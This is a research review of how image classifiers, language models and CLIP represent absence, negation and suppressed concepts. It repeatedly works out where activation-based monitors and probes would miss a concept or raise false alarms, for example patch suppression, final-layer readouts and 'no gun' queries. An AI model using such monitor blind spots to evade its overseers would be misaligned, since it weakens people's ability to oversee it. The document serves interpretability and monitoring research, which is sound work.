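We can't attribute most of that difference to suppression, because a patch showing part of a German shepherd also adds evidence for "German shepherd". When Hesse and colleagues let the patches lower activations but not raise them, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So suppression alone changes some answers, but far fewer than you might conclude from the 84% figure. The test used patches selected for only one channel, and patches selected for several might have had a larger effect.

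### When a label contains "NOT"

An older method, from Mu and Andreas's *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), already labels units with logical formulas that can include NOT. For a scene classifier, the method finds the places in images where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with annotated regions for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours. It then combines the concepts with AND, OR and NOT, searching for the formula whose regions overlap most with those places.

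The formula for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A simpler version of the method had labelled another unit "bullring", but that unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned something meaningful. Ten of those 88 had formulas of the form "this AND NOT that".

These formulas seem to describe encoded absence, so Hesse and colleagues included them in the patch test. For each channel with a NOT in its formula, they pasted in a patch showing the negated concept. It had practically the same effect as a random patch. In VGG19 the averages were 2.51 with the negated concept and 2.53 with a random patch, and in ResNet-50 both were 0.15.

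The procedure adds "NOT blue" to a unit's formula when the unit's active regions rarely overlap with blue ones. A unit that blue inhibits would show this pattern, but so would a unit that responds to green or brown water and is unaffected by blue. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof, and against concluding that a network doesn't encode a concept because the concept appears in no formula.

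The patch test is somewhat unfair to their method, though, because "water AND NOT blue" is about the colour of the water, and a blue patch in the corner doesn't change that colour. When Mu and Andreas made the water itself blue, many classifiers changed their answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto". But recolouring the water also removes the non-blue water that excites the unit, so this result doesn't show inhibition either.

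### A shortcut that survived its removal

The skin-lesion experiment is closer to a practical safety problem because it involves a check that seemed to work. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied a public collection of images for training skin-cancer classifiers. About half of the benign lesions appear next to a colourful patch, such as a plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. A classifier trained on these images learns to use the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

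Rieger and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty during training whenever the patch's pixels contributed to the classifier's answer. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. The collection had no malignant lesions with patches, so they couldn't use it to test how the classifier would treat one. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), which used the same images, notes that outlining patches only where they appear doesn't fully describe the misleading correlation.

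Hesse and colleagues recreated the problem in a controlled setting using artificial patches. They put a patch on every benign training image and on no malignant one. They then trained a version of ResNet-50 under three conditions: no penalty, a penalty on the patch's contribution to the "benign" output, and penalties on its contributions to both outputs. The penalty on the "malignant" output uses non-target attribution because it concerns a benign image's effect on the opposite answer.

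The trained classifiers were then tested on images with the patches on the malignant lesions instead, and on images with no patches. The accuracies below are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Malignant lesions with patches | All lesions, patches on malignant ones | All lesions, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Penalty on "benign" output | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
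| Penalty on both outputs | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With a penalty on the "benign" output alone, the classifier looked largely repaired on images without patches, but it still misclassified 83% of malignant lesions that had a patch. The classifier picks whichever output is higher, so a patch can tip the decision towards "benign" by raising that output or by lowering the "malignant" one. The penalty prevented only the first effect. Attribution maps confirmed that the patch still had a clearly negative effect on the "malignant" output.

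This can be described as relying on the patch's absence, because a missing patch counts in favour of "malignant". The classifier didn't need a new concept for that. It used the same correlation between patches and benign lesions, but through an output that the penalty ignored. Checking a model by looking for a suspicious cue and its effect on the expected output can miss this.

Penalising both outputs helped a lot, but some of the bias remained. In the inverted test, the classifier's accuracy was 0.43, so it still missed more than half of the malignant lesions with patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, but they base this on images without patches, where its accuracy of 0.81 equals that of a classifier trained without any patches.

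The rise from 0.77 to 0.81 is also modest. Standard deviations across runs were 0.01 and 0.03, and each penalty was set to the strength that worked best on unbiased data. All the gain came from benign lesions, where accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.74, while accuracy on malignant lesions stayed at 0.88.

The extra penalty still helped when only half of the training samples had the bias. It raised average accuracy with inverted patches from 0.46 to 0.64 and left accuracy without patches at 0.83. In a vision transformer, the gains were smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60 with inverted patches and from 0.71 to 0.74 without patches.

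### Is it really inhibition?

Two years before these experiments, *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gave several reasons to be careful with the images that activate a unit least. Hesse and colleagues don't cite the paper, but their results partly answer its concerns.

One reason is that the ReLU turns −1 and −10 into the same 0, so later layers receive the same input from a slightly inhibited unit as from a strongly inhibited one. Training therefore does little to control how far below zero a value falls, and the image with the lowest value needn't be special in any way the network uses. Hamblin and colleagues found that the least-activating images in late layers do look arbitrary.

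Inhibition does make a difference when there is excitation for it to cancel. Hamblin and colleagues therefore propose looking at *maximally tense images*, which both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature. If some parts of an image add 6 to a unit and others subtract 6, the unit ends up at 0, as it would for an unrelated image, but without the inhibition it would be at 6. For the unit that computes complaint minus threat, a complaint that contains a threat is a tense input, but a threat alone isn't, because there is no excitation for it to cancel. To show the different ways images can excite and inhibit a feature, Hamblin and colleagues arrange them in a map called an attribution atlas.

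The patch test in effect makes tense images by hand. It starts with photographs that strongly excite a channel and adds a patch that lowers the channel's activation. This shows that the least-activating patches also lower active channels, which answers part of the ReLU objection.

The large drops in the table could also exaggerate how much suppression the rest of the network receives, because the reported averages come from before the ReLU. (They sometimes fall below zero, which would be impossible after it.) Suppose a channel has the value 0.2 at each of 49 positions in an image, and a patch in the corner pushes four of them down to −1.5. The average before the ReLU falls from 0.20 to 0.06, but the average after it falls only to 0.18, because the four negative values become 0. The next layer therefore receives almost the same signal as before. The test that allowed patches only to lower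 activations is better evidence, because the suppression had to change the final answer, but the effect was much smaller.

The objection is weaker for networks without a hard cutoff at zero. Many language models use smoother functions that let small negative values through. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that certain neurons in language models use negative values to distinguish syntactic patterns, which an analysis of only positive values would miss.

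*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from the visual cortex of macaques in which many neurons were excited by one visual feature and suppressed by a different, specific one. These neurons fire at a raised rate even when the animal sees only a grey screen, so their activity can fall below that baseline. An inhibited ReLU unit that is already at zero can't go any lower. The finding makes it more plausible in principle that least-activating images are meaningful rather than arbitrary, but for image classifiers the main evidence for this is still a few hand-picked examples.

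Superposition is the hardest of the objections to answer, because overlapping features can lower one another's readings by accident. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also treat a negative weight between two neurons as inhibition. If a later unit for a dog breed had a negative weight from this neuron to help rule out cats, the front of a car would lower the dog unit too, although cars are no evidence against dogs. Hamblin and colleagues show with toy models that this kind of interference produces the same mix of positive and negative attributions as a tense image, so their method can't tell the two apart.

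The 2026 experiments by Hesse and colleagues don't settle whether networks use absence purposefully. They count any family of inputs that lowers a unit's activation as a concept whose absence the unit encodes, so accidental interference qualifies. They argue that overlapping features only add to the list of things a unit encodes, which is consistent with their definition but weakens the claim of purposeful use. Nearly every channel has patches that suppress it, but interference explains this just as well, since a search through enough images will probably find something that lowers almost any unit's activation. A more telling experiment, which they didn't run, would remove the negative connections from Leonberger features to the Border Collie channel and check whether the classifier confuses the two breeds more often.

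Neither they nor Hamblin and colleagues tested a monitor. Whether the suppression is purposeful may not matter much for a monitor. After someone pastes part of a Leonberger into the corner of a photograph of a Border Collie, the channel that responds to Border Collies has a lower value, even though the Border Collie is still there. An alarm based on that channel alone could miss the Border Collie either way, while a probe that reads many channels might still find it.

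The effect may not be as strong in language models as in image classifiers. An ImageNet classifier is trained to choose one label for each photograph, so evidence for one breed is evidence against the others. A message, however, can be both a joke and a threat, and a language model continuing the conversation may need to represent both.

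## How language and image-text models compute "not"

Text can name a concept in order to deny it, which a photograph can't do. The phrase "an animal that is not an amphibian" contains the word "amphibian", so a language model has to process the concept before it can rule it out. How the model rules it out affects where a monitor for amphibians would still score high.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested two ways a model might process "not an amphibian". In *suppression*, the model promotes animals in general as answers and then demotes amphibians. In *construction*, it builds a new representation of "not an amphibian", which directly promotes answers such as mammals. Suppression would lower an amphibian monitor's reading. Construction would also move the information into a different concept, which that monitor doesn't cover.

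### Models that respond to "not" but answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, for a total of 648 prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". They paired each prompt with an affirmative version that replaced "not" with "indeed" and had a different correct answer. For example, the answer to one negated prompt was "dog", and the answer to its affirmative version was "frog". They tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters, none of them trained for chat.

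The models preferred the correct answer on more than 91% of affirmative prompts but on 45% to 58% of negated ones. A typical mistake was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, changing "indeed" to "not" moved the model's preference in the right direction. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points on the affirmative prompt and by 1 point on the negated one, the model has responded to "not" but still answers "frog".

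The fault lay partly in the later layers. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Zhou and colleagues switched it off at the end of the prompt by letting the last token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no meaning. With attention off from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They report results from each model's best layer on these same prompts, so the gains are somewhat overstated. They conclude that late attention heads promote words that usually go with a concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian", even after a "not".

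A model's answer can therefore fail to show how well its earlier layers handled a negation, and a monitor that reads those layers may get better information than the answer gives.

### From "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues then traced the negation through two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At the last token of Y, a linear classifier separated negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly by layer 4. The word "not" shifted the activations in roughly the same direction for different concepts, so the activation at this point looks like Y plus a general "not".

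Middle layers carry the information to the end of the prompt. In Llama, switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while switching it off around layer 17 increased accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the middle layers pass on. A language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the output of an earlier component, which shows which words' scores that component raises or lowers. The attention outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

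A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers. It found words related to "not Y" in more than 80% of the examples, and words related to Y among the most suppressed words in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction plays the larger part.

The 80% figure depends on a language model's judgement, and with 90 words for each prompt, some matches could arise by chance. The peak in matches at layer 14 is more convincing, because that layer also stood out in the attention experiment. The comparison with 30% is less secure, because a component could suppress a concept even if the logit lens shows no recognisable words for it.

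The evidence on the last step, from "solid" to an actual answer, is thin. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 SAE latents by hand for each of about 20 prompts, and found latents that clearly promoted a suitable answer for only 8. One latent promoted "metal" and "silver" after "not gases", and another promoted "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. The study also covers only explicit negators such as "not" and "cannot", and leaves out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody".

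### What this would mean for a monitor

Zhou and colleagues didn't test a monitor, so what follows is inferred from their results. Suppose that, at the token for Y, the first coordinate represents Y and the second represents "not", so an affirmed Y is (1, 0) and a negated Y is (1, 1). A monitor with weights (1, 0) gives both a score of 1. It detects the concept in both cases, so it raises a false alarm whenever someone denies Y. Weights of (1, −1) would separate the two, but the monitor's training data must include denials for it to learn them.

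Averaging over tokens can undo this. "He has a gun, not a knife" and "He has a knife, not a gun" each contribute one gun, one knife and one "not", so in this simple picture their averages are identical. A monitor that scores each token separately can still detect which weapon is negated.

By the end of the prompt, much of the information has moved. A monitor for "gas" that reads only the last token may get a low score while the model represents "solid" strongly. That is useful if the monitor is meant to predict whether the answer will be about gas, but it is a problem if the dangerous state is an absence, such as payments made without the customer's consent. The model may represent these as something positive, such as fraud, which a monitor for "consent" wouldn't detect. An engineer who knew this could train a probe on the positive concept instead.

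It isn't clear how far this extends beyond prompts like Zhou's, which ask the model to name something that isn't Y and so force it to come up with an alternative. "I would never hurt you" doesn't ask for one, and "not a threat" has no obvious counterpart in the way that "not gas" has "solid". (Instructions to avoid a concept are a separate case, because the model may need to keep the concept active in order to avoid it.)

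### When the denied answer isn't in the text

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of the mechanism in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which doesn't contain the word "Madrid", so the model has to retrieve the answer it should exclude.

Newer models also have trouble with negation. Yoon and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a negation, and counted how often it gave the same answer again. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across eight models, and was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. They could measure confidence in the open models, which repeated an answer more often when their original confidence in it was higher.

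When the models did change their answer, three things happened inside them. In Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, some attention heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attended more to "the capital of", which promoted cities in general. Certain neurons then promoted a default answer from that category, such as "Paris", which was much the same whichever answer the model had to exclude. This makes the method unreliable, because the default is sometimes the excluded answer.

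In the failures, the same suppression was too weak. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated it.

Both groups find that models promote a positive alternative, but they disagree on whether the model derives it from the excluded concept. The test questions may explain part of the disagreement, since a model could derive "solid" from "not gas" but couldn't derive "Paris" from "not Madrid" alone.

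For a monitor, it matters more whether the text names the concept. In Zhou's prompts, the concept has its own token, where a monitor can read it. Yoon's questions have no token for Madrid, and the model suppresses retrieval of the concept, so a "Madrid" monitor could have little to read anywhere. If the same happens with safety-relevant concepts, a denial that only implies the concept would leave a fainter trace than one that names it.

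Yoon and colleagues also found a general negation signal at the end of the prompt. Adding a negation shifted the activations there in a similar direction across questions, with an average cosine similarity to the mean shift of 0.85 at layer 22 (1 means the same direction). Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. A probe could read this signal, but it would only reveal that the question contained a negation, not what the negation applied to.

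The parts of a model that handle "not" may also work differently on different kinds of text. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found a small set of influential attention heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small. Disabling these heads weakened the model's response to negation on sentences built from templates, but slightly strengthened it on an outside collection of 360 sentence pairs.

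### Combining two negations

Detecting a "not" doesn't show what the model infers from it. For example, the statement that John did not visit a place contradicts the claim that he visited it, confirms the claim that he did not, and doesn't determine whether he visited another place.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, write this as a product. Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, let q be the same for the claim, and let m be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Then

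result = m × p × q,

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. Two negated sentences about the same visit give 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the claim is true although both sentences contain "not". The product pq is another XOR, so a linear probe can read it only if the model has already computed it.

Two models that solve this task, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, appear to compute it. For each variable, Doan and colleagues searched for a 64-dimensional part of the activation that carries it. They tested each candidate by copying it from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. At the last token of the claim, the part for pq passed this test in over 99% of cases and the part for m in about 88% to 91%.

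The two parts also work together. In one experiment, the original events didn't match, so the model's normal answer was "unknown". Copying in both a match and a value for pq produced the intended "true" or "false" in 63% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and the answer. Copying in only one produced the intended answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

However, the effect of the pq part depended on the context it came from. Copying it from a prompt with the same value of pq should leave the answer unchanged. The answer stayed the same in 85.5% to 98.4% of cases when the events in the two prompts matched, but in only 0.1% to 13.5% when they didn't. Doan and colleagues point out that their search hadn't trained on this condition, so the model might have a context-independent code they didn't find.

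The part they did find is a feature whose meaning depends on context. A monitor that read it as "the model thinks this claim is false" could be right when the text addresses the claim and produce meaningless scores when it doesn't. The monitor would also need to read whether the text and the claim are about the same event. Even when they are, the experiments can't distinguish a representation of whether the two polarities agree from the model's final decision between true and false. Probes for truth in general have related trouble with negated statements.

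Some evidence suggests that these representations don't depend on particular words. The part for pq, found using only "did not", worked almost as well for "failed to", which has no negation word. In a small selection of naturally written sentence pairs, copying that part had the predicted effect on the choice between true and false in 84% to 95% of cases. But Doan and colleagues traced only two models, which they chose because they could do the task. Four of the seven models they first considered were right less than 60% of the time when the events didn't match.

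### When "a dog" and "no dog" look alike

The language models in these studies register "not" even when they answer wrongly, but models that match images with text often seem to lose that information. The best known of these, CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder produces a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and CLIP's training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. An operator can therefore check photographs for guns without training a probe, by comparing each photograph's embedding with that of the text "a photo of a gun".

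In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested such models on NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. For each image, they listed some objects it contains and some that are absent but often appear with them. From these lists, they wrote search queries such as "a beach with no people" and multiple-choice questions with four descriptions of one image. The wrong descriptions state either that a missing object is present or that a present object is missing.

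The best of five versions of CLIP averaged 39% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, and larger models did no better. On photographs from one collection, VOC2007, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% when it was purely negative.

A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, so the model must be misusing some information. If a photograph shows a dog and no cat, a model that matches words with objects and ignores "not" will prefer the false caption "This image does not include a dog" to the true caption "This image does not include a cat", because the dog is in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues call this *affirmation bias*. In plots of the text embeddings, captions with and without a negation overlapped, whereas a text-only sentence encoder separated them clearly.

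An operator who adds a second description, "a photo with no gun", to improve the gun check could run into this bias. Both descriptions mention a gun, so a photograph of a gun may match the second as well as the first, and the check may pass it as safe. A filter that compares captions with "gun" would make the opposite error and flag "no guns allowed", because the caption mentions guns even though it doesn't say that one is present.

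One likely cause is the training data. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a count in which only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, contained a negation word. People rarely caption a photograph with what it doesn't show, so a model can learn to match most captions to their images while ignoring "no".

Alhamoud and colleagues therefore trained CLIP further on millions of captions with negations. Its multiple-choice accuracy on photographs from another collection, COCO, rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when they also trained it on multiple-choice questions. In searches with a negation, the right image was among the top five results 57.8% of the time, up from 48.0%. But training only on ordinary captions from the same source raised that share to 54.5%, so most of the improvement in search didn't come from the negations. The negated examples did matter for multiple-choice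 accuracy, which fell to 34.7% with ordinary captions.

### Is the negation missing from CLIP?

A two-dimensional plot shows only the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so the overlap in the plots doesn't prove that CLIP's text encoder has lost the negation. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, had already traced the negation through the encoder. They copied activations from a sentence like "There are no giraffes" into the processing of "There are some giraffes", one token and layer at a time, and measured how much of the effect of "no" this restored. In cases that CLIP handled correctly, the information stayed mainly at the word "no" in the first three layers. It shifted towards the last two tokens at layer 4, and from about layer 8 it was concentrated in the last token, which CLIP uses for the embedding.

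Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a single direction that encodes negation. They had a language model write negated versions of 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish these from the originals. In all three CLIP models they tested, the classifier was at least 99% accurate at layer 4. The middle layers encoded negation better than the early and late ones.

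A classifier like this only has to recognise that a caption contains a negation, so it could succeed without any information about which object is absent. A monitor for guns would also need that information. Sammani and colleagues showed that the direction affects CLIP's behaviour. They moved the text activations slightly along it at every layer and searched 25,000 photographs with short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". A vision-language model judged whether each result fitted the query and left out the unwanted object.

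Steering raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%, as scored by the largest of three judge models. The further-trained CLIP from Alhamoud and colleagues reached 53.1% by this measure, and did slightly better than steering with the two smaller judges. Steering did better across the top five results with all three judges, and it needed far less data. In a test of only ten queries on unusual scenes, it raised the score from 0.6 to 0.8, a difference of two queries.

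So the "not" is available inside the text encoder, but it has little influence on how CLIP matches text with images. This is compatible with a theoretical argument, also cited in *Know-Thy-Not*, that no shared embedding space like CLIP's can represent both basic content and negation. The classifier worked best on the text encoder's middle layers, before CLIP produces the embedding it compares with images. A monitor's choice of layer could matter a great deal, because a probe on layer 4 can detect a negation that has little effect on a comparison of final embeddings.

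Other researchers have tried to recover the denied concept from the embedding. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, trained a small add-on that estimates what a caption denies and then lowers the caption's match with images that contain it. Its accuracy was 96.6% on captions like those it was trained on but only 34.5% on multiple-choice questions from NegBench, so a method that detects negation in one style of sentence may miss it in another.

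### Reading absence from evidence of presence

The operator checking for guns can treat a low match with "a photo of a gun" as evidence that there isn't one, so CLIP doesn't have to interpret the phrase "no gun" correctly. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that images of the same kind of object form compact clusters in CLIP's space, so a similarity threshold can mark which images fall outside a concept. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction based on this idea in seven languages. Its effect varied by language, but it helped a lot in some, including English and Greek.

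Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, turn evidence of presence into a score for absence. For a description like "no chair", their method measures the evidence e for a chair in the image and reflects it around a reference level c:

score for "no chair" = 2c − e.

If c is 0.25, strong evidence of 0.30 gives a score of 0.20, and weak evidence of 0.15 gives 0.35. A separate small text model finds the denied object, so CLIP only checks the image for a chair and no longer processes the negation.

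The full method raised one version of CLIP's score on NegBench's multiple-choice questions from COCO from 24.8% to 82.4%. That result depends on a variant that compares the evidence for all the objects named in the four answers, and a monitor examining a single image has no such list. The fixed reference level doesn't need a list, and the method also improved searches without the comparison. But Pokhrel and colleagues caution that their scores rank descriptions and aren't calibrated probabilities that something is absent.

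The approach also works only when the negation applies to an object. Finding a skier in a photograph doesn't settle whether it shows "a skier not looking at the camera". A monitor for "a payment without consent" would have the same problem, because evidence of a payment doesn't show whether there was consent.

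## What stays readable when a concept is suppressed or hidden

If you tell a language model not to mention white bears, a probe for white bears can usually still find them in its activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati showed this for 17 kinds of concept, including weapons, self-harm and fraud, in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. Their result is evidence against the simplest version of the blind spot, in which a concept vanishes from the activations once the model keeps it out of its text. But the prompt has to identify a concept to prohibit it, so the probe may only be detecting the instruction. Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models partly avoid this problem. In a few of these experiments, the usual signal for a concept falls to almost nothing, and sometimes the low value itself affects what the model does.

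### An instruction not to mention something

The study's name refers to a 1987 psychology experiment in which trying not to think of a white bear could make the thought more persistent. To look for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Ramnauth and Scassellati wrote five versions of each of 136 prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment." One was the plain prompt, another asked the model to include a white bear, and a third told it not to mention one. An indirect version prohibited "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming it, and a control version prohibited something unrelated, such as flowers.

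They trained linear probes for each concept at each layer and read the activations in three ways. The table gives the average probe scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row comes from the layer where prohibiting the concept by name made the largest difference from the plain prompt.

| Tokens read | Layer | Plain prompt | Request for the concept | Prohibition by name | Prohibition by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
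| Last token only | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 |

At the last token, the prohibition raised the score by 0.278, and the effect faded in later layers. Averaged over all tokens, the increase was 0.632 and lasted through most of the model. A prohibition didn't generally make a concept more readable than a request for it did, so Ramnauth and Scassellati don't claim to have found the full white bear effect.

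These results suggest that a monitor that averages over a whole conversation would raise false alarms rather than miss threats. If an operator's standing instructions include "do not discuss self-harm", a self-harm monitor could give every conversation a high score, even one about recipes.

### Does the probe only detect the instruction?

The prohibition contains the words "white bear", which alone could account for nearly all of the gap in the study's probe scores between prohibitions and plain prompts. Layer 0 is the model's input, before any layer has combined information from different words. A probe that reads the concept's own tokens there already scores 0.802 for both requests and prohibitions, compared with 0.219 for plain prompts. After the last layer, the scores are 0.870 for requests, 0.846 for prohibitions and 0.258 for plain prompts. The gap between prohibitions and plain prompts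 is therefore 0.58 at layer 0 and 0.59 after the last layer.

At layer 3, last-token scores were slightly lower for prompts that asked for the concept than for prompts that never mentioned it. This shouldn't happen if the probe measures how strongly the model represents the concept. The wording of the prompts may explain it. In the published examples, the prohibition ends with the concept's name, while the request ends with "in the description". The last token of a prohibition therefore comes right after the name, and the probe may be picking up the nearest words.

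Prohibiting a description of the concept, rather than its name, tests this objection more directly. Averaged over all layers, Llama's probes scored 0.138 for plain prompts, 0.553 when the prompt prohibited the description, and 0.772 when it asked for the concept by name. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT showed the same order, so the exact name can't be the whole explanation for the effect.

"A large white mammal living in arctic regions" describes a white bear, so a model that reads the phrase may represent the animal whether or not it is told to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't give the model the same description without the prohibition, which would have been a fairer comparison.

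They also looked for signs that the prohibited concept still influences what the model writes. For example, a model that can't mention knives might write about chopping boards. They scored how close each output was in meaning to the concept. The average was 0.285 after a prohibition, 0.273 after a plain prompt and 0.395 after a request. When the prompt prohibited something unrelated, the average was 0.297, so the text was slightly closer to the concept than when the concept itself was prohibited.

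That makes it hard to attribute the small rise to a hidden concept. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the analysis excluded outputs that named the concept despite the prohibition, while outputs in the other conditions were allowed to name it and sometimes did.

Some attention heads attended more to the concept's words after a prohibition than after a request, although overall attention to those words was slightly lower. The increase in those heads is what you might expect if the model keeps track of what it has to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational because it shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

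### An instruction not to think about something

A cleaner test would look for the concept in text that has nothing to do with it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. They then measured the word's representation on the sentence's tokens.

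To get a direction for "aquariums", the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They used the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations to measure how strongly the model represented the word, with similarities for unrelated words as a baseline.

All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and most still represented it above the baseline when told *not* to. Some trace of a prohibited concept therefore spreads beyond the tokens that name it. The researchers suggest that certain attention heads copy a little of everything that came earlier, and that the instruction makes a word more or less worth attending to.

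Promising a reward or a punishment for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as the instructions. But the model's representation of aquariums differed much less, or not at all, between remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", so a "not" near the word wasn't enough to weaken it.

The difference between the two instructions also depended on the layer. It usually appeared in the second half of the model and shrank towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation returned to the baseline by the final layer, even when the instruction was to think about the word. In the older Claude 3 models, it stayed above the baseline. A monitor on the final layer of Opus 4.1 could therefore miss a concept that is easy to detect two thirds of the way through. These results varied a lot between words and sentences, and they come from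 only a few prompt templates.

In earlier work, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) described "suppression neurons" in GPT-2 models. These neurons lower the scores of particular groups of possible next words and are most common near the final layers. Such a neuron can keep a word out of the text while earlier layers still represent the concept. Opus 4.1 may do this without a special mechanism. The Anthropic researchers suggest that as the model becomes confident about the next word of the sentence, that word may outweigh everything else.

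### An emotion that someone denies

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a text denies an emotion, hides it or attributes it to someone else. They had the model write 12 stories for each pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics. Each story had a character who felt the emotion, but it wasn't allowed to name the emotion. To get an emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed some directions along which activations vary a lot in neutral text. The vectors represent emotion concepts, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

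In one test, a user says either that they are feeling an emotion or that they are not. At the emotion word, the emotion's vector is about equally active in early layers in both cases. By the late layers, its activation is near zero for the denial and clearly positive for the affirmation. At the end of the user's statement, the two cases are distinguishable even in early layers. A monitor that reads the emotion word in an early layer could therefore raise a false alarm when someone says they aren't angry, while one that reads it in a late layer probably wouldn't.

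A value near zero can still mean either that someone denied an emotion or that it never came up, so an operator who wants to detect denials of anger would need another signal.

A negative reading doesn't necessarily mean that the text denies the concept either. The vectors for joy and sadness point in partly opposite directions, so a joyful sentence could push the "sad" reading below zero even if it doesn't mention sadness.

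It's also unclear how much these vectors capture beyond ordinary word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the method with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging these lists over a story was enough to identify its emotion, even for new topics and for stories that didn't name the emotion. For example, one of Claude's stories for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, and words for such events often occur near "desperate".

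Static vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of the result, although directions computed from stories had AUCs 0.04 to 0.13 higher. The replication used new stories because the originals weren't available, so it tests the method rather than Claude.

Word associations don't explain the result for denials, though, because adding "not" barely changes an average of fixed word vectors. They also don't easily explain another test, in which a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. The prompts differ only in the dose, but the "terrified" vector was more active in late layers for the dangerous dose of 8,000 milligrams.

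### Whose anger is it?

A model following a conversation has to track more than one speaker's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They then computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, separately for the human's turns and the assistant's turns.

The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and the vectors for the other party's emotion were also similar. But the vector for "the speaker is angry" was nearly at right angles to the vector for "the other person is angry". The same pattern appeared in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2", so it isn't specific to AI assistants.

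The vectors from the stories resemble those for the current speaker's emotions. A monitor based on them could therefore score close to zero for anger while the assistant is answering an angry user, even though the model represents the user's anger along another direction. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the vector for "the other person is angry" to the model's activations as it replied to a simple greeting, the model apologised. When they added the vector for "the other person is afraid", it offered reassurance.

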